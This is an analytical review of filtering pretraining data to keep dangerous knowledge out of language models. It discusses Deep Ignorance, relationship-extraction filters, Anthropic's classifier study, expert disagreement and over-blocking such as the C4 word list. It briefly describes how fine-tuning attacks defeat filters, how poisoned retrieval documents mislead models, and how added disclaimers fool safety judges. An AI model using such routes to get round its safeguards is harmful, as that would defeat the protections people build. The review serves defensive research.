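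In another test, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. They asked the models each question once without the abstract ("closed book") and once with it ("open book"). The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, so although the filter had removed knowledge, it had not removed the ability to read and use a scientific text.

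Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that open-book use can also be an advantage. A company that controls access to its model could leave dual-use knowledge (which has both legitimate and harmful purposes) out of training and let trusted users look it up in a separate database. If a user can find the dangerous text by searching anyway, a model that only repeats it adds little.

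They also tried replacing the dangerous knowledge with false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with subtle or glaring errors, then mixed the results into the annealing data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because any text about biology made the models better at picking plausible answers. A developer who tried to block "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" by adding pages that name another city would probably have similar difficulties, at least if different pages contradict each other.

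### What the classifier recognises

The classifier learned to separate two sets of documents, so it detects whether a new document resembles one of those sets. The training examples didn't mark which statements made a document dangerous, so the classifier could use any feature that distinguished the two sets, including vocabulary, style and subject.

Some of those features are poor signs of dangerous content. WMDP used keywords to keep sensitive subjects out of the general biology papers. A classifier trained on the two collections could therefore do well by relying on those keywords, even in text that contained nothing dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues also told Llama to favour removal when labelling technical text about COVID.

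Some of the documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data contain no biology worth blocking. One was a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament, which mentions COVID-19 as the reason the organisers cancelled the event. Another was a news report on oil prices and the Omicron variant. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that false positives are probably common, though they looked at only a small sample.

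They did not measure error rates on the real corpus. On their labelled test set, the word list had the 44% precision and 98% recall that later papers quote. But over a third of the documents in that set were targets, and targets are much rarer on the web. Suppose the stricter version of the classifier, with its threshold of 0.5, is about right, and 0.94% of the main corpus is target text. A word list that removes 8.42% of the corpus would then have a precision of at most 11%. The assumption is rough, but it suggests that 44% is too high for ordinary web text.

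More training examples could reduce such errors, and O'Brien and colleagues regard this as a solvable engineering problem. But even a perfect topic classifier would not be a relationship filter. Imagine one trained on articles about European geography. It would probably give high scores to all three of these sentences:

- Warsaw is the capital of Poland.
- Kraków was once the capital of Poland.
- Warsaw is the largest city in Poland.

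A single score doesn't indicate which facts a sentence states, so it can't help a developer who wants to remove only one of them. The developer could train a classifier on passages that do and do not state that fact. This might work for one fact, but a list of thousands would require labelled examples for each.

The filter also can't detect facts that follow only from combining documents, because the rule above calculates *s*(*d*) from the document *d* alone. If one page gives the address of the Polish parliament and another says that Poland's parliament sits in its capital, the two together reveal the capital, but the filter scores them separately. It even scores the chunks of a long document separately, so the same problem can arise within one book. No choice of threshold changes this. In the case of fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a document classifier could have prevented the inference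 only by removing one of the two medical subjects almost completely.

### Why broad filters may work better

A topic filter, however, removes a subject more or less completely. If it deletes most of the text in a field, it also deletes most of the facts from which a reader could derive the target knowledge, including facts that nobody thought to list. Some of the over-blocking therefore adds to the protection. This would help explain why the second International AI Safety Report finds that filtering works better for broad domains than for narrow behaviours.

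O'Brien and colleagues offer a different explanation for why filtering sometimes fails. They distinguish knowledge, such as scientific facts, from propensities, such as a tendency to write insults or to go along with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works for knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, while a model can pick up a propensity from almost anywhere in the data.

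They tested this on two models with 1.7 billion parameters from another research group, one of which had been trained without toxic and other harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably easier to steer into misbehaving with a prompt full of bad examples. The models are small, and they differ from the biology models in more than the type of filter, so the result is suggestive at best.

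A single relationship is a hard case for both explanations. It is precise knowledge, which counts in favour of filtering, but also very narrow, so most of the supporting facts would stay in the corpus. How often the relationship appears matters too. Millions of pages say or imply that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, while an obscure technical relationship might appear in a few dozen papers. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the obscure one should be much easier to keep out, provided the model can't infer it from other facts.

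### Adding a stage that extracts relationships

O'Brien and colleagues note that adding further stages to their filter could make it more precise. One such stage could list the relationships stated in each flagged document and compare them with the blocked ones.

The nearest published design is *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which filters the documents a model retrieves when answering questions, not its training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. An attacker can "poison" the database with false documents, for instance to make the model name the wrong president. The filter is meant to find and remove these documents.

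The extractor prompts a large language model to read a document *d* and return (*E*, *I*, *R*). *E* is the set of entities in the document, including those mentioned only implicitly. *I* is the document's intent, or apparent purpose. *R* is the set of relations between the entities. The filter then builds a graph with the entities as points and the relations as lines between them.

Si and colleagues also build such graphs for a few documents they have checked by hand. Given the graphs as written triples, a language model scores how similar each new graph is to the checked ones, from 0 to 1. A low score marks the document as suspicious. They reason that true documents tend to have well-connected graphs, while a planted falsehood often has little to do with the text around it.

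A second test groups documents by how similar their text is, since an attacker's documents often resemble one another. The system deletes a document only if both tests flag it, to keep as much useful material as possible. Si and colleagues report that their full system, which also checks for contradictions before the model answers, beats earlier defences on three question-answering benchmarks.

A relationship filter could borrow the extractor but would need a different comparison. SeCon-RAG looks for documents that differ from trusted ones, whereas a relationship filter would look for documents that match a blocked triple. For the dumpling recipe, the extractor might return:

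- **Entities:** the grandmother, dumplings, Warsaw, Poland
- **Intent:** to share a family recipe
- **Relations:** (grandmother, moved to, Warsaw), (Warsaw, capital of, Poland)

The filter would then match the second relation against its list. It would have to treat "Warszawa" and "Warsaw" as the same city, and "seat of government" as similar but not identical to "capital of". The intent could help when the same statement is harmful in one setting and harmless in another, as in Anthropic's classifier comparison.

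The extractor could make errors because of what it learned in training. If it has learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, it might list that relation for any page that mentions both, even if the page doesn't imply it. The filter would then delete far too much. This is less of a concern for Si and colleagues, because they compare whole graphs instead of searching for one particular line. A developer could test for the problem with invented countries and cities, which the extractor can't have learned about.

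The new stage's position also matters. If it sees only documents that the earlier stages flagged, it can clear harmless documents but can't find target documents that those stages missed. The dumpling recipe would never reach it, because the word list finds only one term in it. Suppose the word list catches 98% of the target documents, the classifier 95% of those it sees, and the extractor 90% of those it sees. If their errors are independent, the three together catch 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 84%.

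Running the extractor on every document would avoid this loss but take far more compute. Reading *D* tokens with a model of *P* parameters takes about 2*PD* operations. A 70-billion-parameter model would therefore need 7 × 10²² operations to read the main corpus of 500 billion tokens, more than twice the compute O'Brien and colleagues used to train a model. Reading only the 8.42% of documents that the word list flagged would take about 19% of the training compute with the same extractor, or about 2% with an extractor of 8 billion parameters. These figures leave out the compute needed to write the triples, and they assume that flagged documents are of average length. Long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, so the true figures would probably be higher.

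Running a given extractor takes a smaller share of compute for developers who train larger models, because the extractor uses the same compute per token whatever model the text will later train. A large laboratory probably has enough compute to run a small extractor on the flagged documents. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a small extractor would be accurate enough on pretraining data.

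A developer could also use the extractor only to reduce over-blocking, by restoring any flagged document that states no blocked relationship. The basketball article and the oil report would return to the corpus. So would many scientific papers that don't state a blocked relationship but contain facts from which a reader could derive one. As the filter becomes more precise, it depends more on having a complete list of blocked relationships.

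### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found that developers including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI mention filters without giving precise details. One document they cite is the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. The documents also don't explain precisely how the developers checked whether the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of these filters resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance*, let alone whether it accounts for relationships.

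The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published a year later, is not much more informative about filtering. Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report covers safety filtering in one paragraph, which mentions removing sexual content and personal data, and deleting duplicate and near-duplicate text so that the model memorises less. Deleting duplicates does little to remove a relationship, because thousands of pages can state it in different words. The paragraph gives no thresholds, error rates or share of text removed, and it doesn't mention biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

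Elsewhere in its report, Reflection says it took care to preserve valuable text on science, mathematics and code. Beam scored 48.5% on a test of routine molecular biology, well above the test's 33% benchmark for human experts. General laboratory knowledge isn't dangerous in itself, but the score suggests that Beam's training data contained plenty of biology. Reflection rates the model's biological risk as "Limited", meaning the model adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. A model could earn that rating even if its developer didn't filter biology at all, as long as similar models contain as much biological knowledge.

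Developers have good reasons not to publish everything, since an attacker could learn what to look for from a list of blocked terms or relationships. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed and blacked out parts of their prompts, but they published their thresholds, error rates, removal rates, test scores and trained models. A company could release the same figures without revealing what is on its list.

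## Why the same statement can be harmful or harmless

The same sentence can be useless or dangerous depending on what other text it is read with, and its effect also depends on who reads it. O'Brien and colleagues' filter scores each document by itself, so it doesn't account for these differences.

As a stand-in for the dangerous case, suppose a geography quiz asks how far Kraków is from Warsaw (about 250 kilometres in a straight line), and a developer doesn't want its model to help contestants cheat. The distance is the target knowledge, and the harm is that a contestant gets the answer.

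### Five things that harm depends on

Whether a statement is harmful depends partly on its function in the document. "Kraków is 250 kilometres from Warsaw" could be part of a pilot's instructions, a line in a history of Polish aviation, or a warning to cyclists that the ride is too long for one day. A classifier that reads the whole document can often tell these apart, though not reliably. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Llama 3.1 8B to rate web pages for risk. An article about a student's motorised sunglasses was rated 4 out of 5, and the model's output listed radiation exposure as one of the reasons. The article opens with a joke that describes the sun as a glowing ball sending out radiation.

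A statement's function also matters less for knowledge than for behaviour. A contestant can learn the answer from the warning to cyclists just as surely as from the pilot's instructions. A warning is safer only if it leaves out the detail the contestant needs.

Harm also depends on specificity. "Kraków is south of Warsaw" is no help in the quiz, "a few hundred kilometres" is some help, and "252 kilometres" gives the answer. A classifier can detect this difference in the text. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 questions for testing when models refuse, draws much the same distinction in biology. Under its approach, a model should answer general or widely known questions even about risky subjects, but refuse detailed ones on a narrow list of topics.

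*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much detail matters in computer security. Experts rated demonstrations of software flaws from 1 (it shows only that the flaw exists) to 4 (it does the damage itself, or nearly). Two models then tried to build working attacks in an isolated test environment, with and without the demonstrations. At level 4, a demonstration raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27. The benefit jumped between levels 2 and 3, where the researchers draw the line between safe and risky.

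Whether a statement is harmful also depends on what else the reader can find. Suppose one page says that an old inn stands on the straight line between the two cities, 100 kilometres from Warsaw, and another page says that the inn is 150 kilometres from Kraków. Neither page gives the answer, but a contestant with both can add the numbers. A document classifier can notice this only if both statements are in the same document. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse, applies this idea to scoring model answers. It rates how easily someone could find each claim and, separately, how hard it would be to put the claims together. An answer can therefore get a high risk rating even if every claim in it is public. However, the method covers only the claims in one answer, not claims scattered over a corpus.

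Whether a statement is harmful also depends on the reader's knowledge and purpose. A contestant who already knows how far the inn is from Warsaw needs only the second page, and one who knows the answer gains nothing from either page. A lorry driver can look up the distance without harming anyone. *CyberDualEval* gives a real example of the effect of prior knowledge. At level 4, the demonstrations added 11 successes for one model but only 5 for the other, which could already do 21 of the 27 tasks without help. At level 3, the model that did better without help (14 of 24 tasks, against 11) again gained less from the demonstrations (3 successes, against 7).

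A classifier can at best guess whom a document was written for, and those readers aren't the people who will use the model. Marshall and colleagues recommend that models answer some dual-use questions only for verified researchers. A company that controls access to a model can do this by checking who is asking. Developers can't make that check when they filter training data, so their decision about a document applies to every user. Marshall and colleagues propose excluding only their narrowest and most dangerous category from training data.

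Finally, later discoveries can change what a statement implies. An eighteenth-century diary might give the distance as 36 "old miles", a unit whose length nobody remembers. The diary is harmless until a historian discovers that an old mile was seven kilometres. Before then, neither a classifier nor a human expert could work out the distance from the diary.

Official definitions allow for this kind of change. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, quote the US government's definition of "dual use research of concern", which covers what people can reasonably anticipate "based on current understanding". A developer can update the filter before training its next model, but an open-weight model already public will keep what it learned from the diary.

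### The combination argument

Call the page with the inn's distance from Warsaw *a*, and the page with its distance from Kraków *b*. Let *H*(*S*) measure the harm that a corpus *S* enables, from 0 (a contestant can't work out the answer) to 1 (a contestant can). Then:

*H*({*a*}) = *H*({*b*}) = 0, but *H*({*a*, *b*}) = 1

An ideal filter would keep *a* or *b* if the corpus contains only one of them, and remove one if it contains both. A filter that scores each document in isolation can't do this. It removes *a* if its score *s*(*a*) exceeds the threshold *t*, and neither number depends on whether the corpus contains *b*. Its decision about each document is therefore the same in every corpus, which leaves four possibilities: it always keeps both, always removes both, always removes only *a*, or always removes only *b*.

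| Fixed decision | Corpus {*a*} | Corpus {*b*} | Corpus {*a*, *b*} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | Correct | Correct | Harm remains |
| Remove *a* only | Loses *a* needlessly | Correct | Correct |
| Remove *b* only | Correct | Loses *b* needlessly | Correct |
| Remove both | Loses *a* needlessly | Loses *b* needlessly | Loses one page too many |

Every row contains at least one mistake. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the argument doesn't rely on the classifier misreading anything.

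When a developer has only one corpus to filter, someone who knows that *b* is in it can label *a* as harmful and train the classifier to remove it. But the information about *b* then comes from that person, and the label may be wrong for the next corpus. Choosing the threshold from the corpus doesn't solve the problem either, because each decision then depends on the other documents only through their scores. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, set their threshold to remove about 5% of the documents in part of their data. Adding *b* would move such a threshold no more than adding any other page with the same score.

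To get all three cases right, a filter would need to know how much harm *a* adds to the rest of the corpus:

Δ(*a* | *S*) = *H*(*S* ∪ {*a*}) − *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is everything except *a*. The added harm is 0 if *S* is empty and 1 if *S* contains *b*. Calculating the added harm requires a record of what the other documents state and a way to recognise when statements together yield the target, which is the problem of closure again. The filter must also decide about *a* and *b* together, because once it has removed one, the other is harmless.

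Checking every pair of documents is impractical. The main corpus in *Deep Ignorance* has about 410 million documents, which make roughly 84 quadrillion pairs, and some inferences require three or more documents. A filter that first extracted triples could instead index which documents contain which facts and look up only the facts used in known derivations, but it would miss any derivation that nobody had listed.

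Copies cause another problem. Suppose each of the two facts about the inn appears on two pages. Removing any one page changes nothing, because its copy remains, so every page has an added harm of 0. A filter that used this number would keep all four pages, and the contestant would get the answer. The filter has to consider the effect of removing all the pages that state a given fact at once, so it has to take account of facts as well as documents. In this respect, a relationship filter is better suited to the problem than a topic filter.

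Chen and colleagues suggest that future filters could use influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects the trained model's behavior. These estimates come from a model that was also trained on the other documents, so they could in principle reflect the presence of *b*. But if each estimate covers only one example, copies may distort it in the same way.

### Anthropic's classifier comparison

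The study by Chen and colleagues shows that harmful text can be hard to recognise even without combinations. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They count six ways of detecting it, but list only five, two of which they built in two versions.

| Method | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model learns from labelled harmful and harmless examples |
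| Prompted constitutional classifier (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads written rules, the "constitution", and flags text that violates them |
| Holdout loss (two versions) | A model specialised in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does |
| FastText | A simple classifier looks at words and pairs of adjacent words |
| Named entities | A text search measures how densely listed names occur |

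They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they used language models to write some. For the harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For the harmful ones, a version of the same model that doesn't refuse requests answered questions from WMDP.

They compared the methods by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

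F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. The list of names was left out of this comparison because it was only meant to catch certain kinds of harm. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the small fine-tuned classifier was used instead, either alone or with one of two others.

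They then pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. To give both models the same number of examples, they drew the filtered data from a larger pool. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Their headline figure is a 33% reduction, which counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

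The filtered model kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Its scores did not drop significantly on tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge, or on a test of ordinary chemistry and biology, where the researchers expected the most damage.

The 33% reduction is less precise than it looks. Chen and colleagues give both scores as ±0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, the reduction has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. The reduction also depends heavily on the score assumed for a model with no relevant knowledge. If clues in the answer options let such a model score 28%, the same two scores would mean a reduction of 51%. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the filter would affect a much more knowledgeable model.

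Adding the list of names to the fine-tuned classifier made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents the list would flag. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter worse, although the prompted classifier had performed best in the earlier comparison. The resulting models scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

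Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that real web documents may differ so much from the synthetic ones that a high F1 on synthetic documents is weak evidence of how well a classifier works on real ones. This seems likely, because every synthetic document was a model's answer to an exam question. None was a news report, a safety leaflet or a forum argument, so the test could hardly show whether a classifier can identify a statement's purpose in its document.

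Their other explanation is that the definition of harm is too nuanced to write into a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labelled examples. Both explanations could be true, and without labelled web pages the researchers couldn't distinguish between them. The way the filter was arranged may also have contributed. If the second step could only clear documents that the first had flagged, the combined filter would have removed less text. This would explain why the filter was weaker, but not why the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one, which may be noise.

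Chen and colleagues also read samples of the text their classifier had flagged and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove. This is some evidence of precision on real documents, but it can't show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

A relationship filter that prompts a language model to extract triples could likewise do very well on short synthetic passages but badly on web text, so a developer would have to test it on real documents before trusting it.

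### How far experts agree

If harm is hard to define, experts may also disagree about it, and then nobody can produce clean labels for a classifier to learn from. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and random ratings give about 0. In *CyberDualEval*, three security experts rated 430 demonstrations on the four-level scale and reached an alpha of 0.615. Pairs of experts chose the same level in 52.5% of comparisons and agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky in 82.4%. A classifier that copied one of these experts perfectly would therefore seem to misjudge safety more than one time in six if another expert checked it.

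Greene and colleagues found wider disagreement in biology. In 2021 they asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four real student projects each. The reviewers' risk ratings varied as much as those of 49 students. On two of the projects, the reviewers' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two reviewers of the same project agreed on about 60% of the possible safety measures, close to the 58% expected if each had endorsed measures at random at the reviewers' average rate of 30%.

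These figures probably overstate the disagreement in ordinary reviews. Greene and colleagues chose projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and their reviewers worked alone and couldn't ask the project teams questions. A group that discussed the projects would probably have agreed more, but its verdict would still depend on who was in it. Two of the eight experts who assessed one project would have stopped it. If those eight are typical, a random panel of five would include nobody who would stop the project about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

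Annotators seem to agree more when asked more precise questions. For *SciHazard*, three doctoral candidates assessed model answers to 173 hazardous questions. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.568 when they rated overall harm, 0.811 when they rated how completely someone could carry out the instructions, and 0.768 when they rated how much the answer added to public knowledge. Li, Xiong and colleagues think that annotators who give a single overall rating differ in how they weigh the last two factors.

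This is encouraging for relationship filters. "Does this passage say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland?" is an even narrower question, and annotators should agree on most answers. But experts will still disagree about which relationships to put on the list, and some of that disagreement is about values rather than facts. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) says that people have to set the acceptable level of dual-use risk because no natural fact determines it.

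The labels in BioTIER look cleaner, since every question went through three rounds of expert review and was included only if the experts reached consensus. But this requirement may leave out the cases that experts disagree about, which a filter for a whole corpus still has to classify.

Careful labelling also takes a long time. Each answer in *SciHazard* took an annotator nearly an hour and a half. At that rate, labelling the 198,184 training documents for the *Deep Ignorance* classifier would take about 150 years of full-time work, so developers will have to rely mostly on models to label documents.

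Model judges agree only moderately with experts when simply prompted. Li, Xiong and colleagues measured this agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of how much an answer added to public knowledge scored 0.397 with a direct prompt and 0.722 with a longer procedure that extracts individual claims and searches the web for each one. That procedure would be far too slow for hundreds of millions of documents.

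They also changed some of the answers to see what affected the judges' scores. When they altered key values so that the instructions no longer worked, a directly prompted judge gave almost the same scores as before. When they added safety disclaimers but left the harmful content in place, the scores from StrongReject, an existing judging method, fell by 54% on average. A filter that made this mistake would keep dangerous text because it came with a warning.

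### Rewriting harmful text with context

Maini and colleagues added context to harmful web pages rather than only deleting them. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite many of the pages in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, with explanations of why the subject is sensitive. One page showed a postcard of a lynching with no explanation, and the model rewrote it as a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The rewritten data came to over 100 billion tokens.

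They first rated pages from 0 (safe) to 5. The model rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 in this way. For pages rated 4 or 5, they generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then "moral education" texts based on those dialogues. They also tried inserting a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, so that when the trained model writes, a search procedure can avoid continuations likely to lead to the tag.

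They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and gave each the usual safety training. Then they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
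| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Deleting everything except the safest pages made the models slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. By contrast, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did. The two results may be compatible, since medical knowledge is very different from the hateful or abusive text that makes up part of what Maini and colleagues filtered. A later paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), reports that timing also matters. With ordinary text generation,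 models were safest when safety interventions began in the middle of pretraining, but with the search procedure, starting at the beginning was best.

Maini and colleagues also argue that training only on safe pages risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but their benchmarks don't show one. The model trained on only the safest pages scored 42.7% on average, and the model trained on all the web text scored 42.8%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model trained with rewritten pages scored 33.0%, slightly below the other two.

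Maini and colleagues measured whether a model complies with harmful requests, not what it knows. Their rewriting is supposed to preserve the facts, so it wouldn't remove target knowledge. If a page is rewritten to explain why nobody should cheat in a quiz but still gives the distance to Kraków, a contestant can still get the answer from it. Chen and colleagues make a similar objection to training with tags, since the model still learns the harmful material and a user may be able to extract it. A developer could instead tell the rewriting model to leave out a particular relationship and keep the rest of the page, but Maini and colleagues didn't test this.

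They did instruct the model to make every sentence safe when read in isolation. The two pages about the inn already meet that standard.

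## Useful knowledge lost to over-blocking

Harmful documents are rare, so even an accurate filter can remove far more harmless text than harmful text. For example, a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents might contain 100,000 harmful ones, or one in 10,000. A filter that catches 95% of harmful documents and wrongly removes 1% of harmless ones would remove 95,000 harmful documents and about 10 million harmless ones. Less than 1% of the documents it removed would be harmful.

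If π is the share of documents that are harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then precision is:

*P* = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

For half of the documents it removes to be harmful, this filter could wrongly remove only about one in every 10,500 harmless documents. Its precision is 99% on a labelled test set in which half the documents are harmful.

A second classifier that checks only the flagged documents has an easier task, because almost 1% of them are harmful, compared with 0.01% of the corpus. Suppose it also has 95% recall. The table shows the results if it wrongly confirms 1% or 20% of the harmless documents it checks.

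| | First stage only | Second stage confirms 1% | Second stage confirms 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 95,000 | 90,250 | 90,250 |
| Harmful documents missed | 5,000 | 9,750 | 9,750 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,999,000 | 99,990 | 1,999,800 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 47% | 4.3% |

The last column is probably closer to practice. The harmless documents that reach the second stage are the ones the first classifier wrongly flagged, often because of their technical vocabulary, and the second classifier may make the same mistake. Either way, the second stage keeps millions of harmless documents that the first stage alone would have removed, but it nearly doubles the number of harmful ones missed.

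A relationship filter's false positives also add up across its list of triples. Suppose the list has 1,000 triples, and the detector for each one wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless documents. In a corpus of about a billion documents, each detector would remove about 100,000 harmless ones. If no two detectors flag the same document, the filter would remove about 100 million harmless documents, or a tenth of the corpus.

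Losing a random 1% of a corpus would probably do a model little harm, but a filter's mistakes aren't random and can fall mostly on one subject. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, and 10 million of them belong to a science close to the target. If the filter wrongly removes 6 million of those and 4 million others, its overall false-positive rate is about 1%, but the neighbouring science loses 60% of its documents.

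### The C4 word list

A filter for offensive language has caused this kind of concentrated loss before. Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from an April 2019 snapshot of the web and trained the language model T5 on it. One of their filters deleted every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally a way to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions.

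*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The deleted documents were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as those that stayed. This is to be expected when a single match removes a document, because a long article has more chances to contain a listed word.

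To see what the list had removed, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Many of the remaining 69% were clearly removed by mistake, though not all, because the list also targeted hateful and obscene language.

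The filter was more likely to delete documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

They also estimated the dialect of each document with a statistical model. The word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so it may misjudge longer web pages, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

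However, the list wasn't the main reason these dialects are rare in C4. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents after filtering, and the removal rate of 42% implies that it made up only about 0.11% before. A developer looking at the whole corpus would hardly have noticed the loss.

Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter web text at all. They point out that the lists also miss a lot of hateful or lewd text because it contains none of the listed words.

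### What later filters changed

Later filters depend less on single words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR 22.01, a web corpus that uses a list of about 3.7 million web addresses and domains to identify adult content. The list comes from a collection that schools also use to control internet access. This filter doesn't flag a medical page for containing a word on a blocklist, but its list includes some social networks because of what their users post, so a dumpling recipe posted there could be lost.

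Developers now tend to combine methods. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe a typical pipeline that blocks listed sites, counts "dirty words" to find adult sites missing from the list, and uses trained classifiers to select high-quality text. Counting these words removes fewer documents than deleting every document that contains one.

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* reports that aggressive filtering with a quality classifier made a GPT-like model worse at a wide range of tasks. It suggests that the classifier's score is only a proxy for quality, and that selecting too strongly for the proxy reduces actual quality. A harm score is also a proxy, so a developer who keeps lowering the threshold for removing text may cause the same problem.

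These changes alter which harmless text is lost and probably reduce the amount. The reduction is hard to estimate for safety filters, because nobody appears to have published a breakdown by dialect or subject, like the one for C4, of what a weapons-knowledge filter removes.

### Losses that averages hide

Developers usually check for over-blocking by comparing average scores on general benchmarks. If a filter lowered a model's score on one of MMLU's 57 subjects by 20 points and didn't change the others, the average over subjects would fall by only 0.35 points, which could easily be noise. The unlearning method published with WMDP caused this kind of concentrated drop in virology and computer security.

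Checking scores on a single subject helps detect lost knowledge, but the test may have too few questions. With 100 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points for one model and about 7 for the difference between two models, so a real loss of 10 points would often not be statistically significant.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* scored about 45% on MMLU with or without filtering, so even the unfiltered ones probably knew little advanced science. The same filter might keep a much stronger model from learning a great deal of research-level knowledge, and an experiment on weak models wouldn't show that loss.

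A better test than MMLU would start from the documents that the filter removed. Experts could read a random sample, pick out the harmless ones, and write questions that those documents answer. The developer would then ask a filtered and an unfiltered model the same questions. These questions would cover the useful knowledge that filtering is most likely to have removed, whereas MMLU mostly covers subjects on which the filter removed few documents.

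The test should also report results by distance from the target. If the blocked triple is (Warsaw, capital of, Poland), the nearest questions would cover facts such as (Warsaw, largest city in, Poland), the next nearest would cover other Polish cities, and the furthest would cover an unrelated topic such as the rules of chess. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* comes close to this for whole subjects by filtering out medicine and measuring the loss in biology. If a filter is meant to leave the model useful to scientists, some of the questions would have to be practical problems from their work that the unfiltered model does well on.

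### The dispute over precision

Researchers disagree about whether a filter can remove dangerous knowledge and still leave a model good at science. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained in 2026 why the company had decided against relying on filtering to address the risk of chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on the models' abilities in those fields, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. He thought more research could have improved those results, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful for science. He acknowledged that the trade-off might be better for subjects with little legitimate use.

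If Wei is right about very specific information, relationship filters have a problem, because they remove the most specific information. But he gave no figures and didn't describe the filters.

*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, Kyle O'Brien, replied that the account left out most of what readers would need to judge it. He asked how much neighbouring knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple word list or in several stages. He also asked whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

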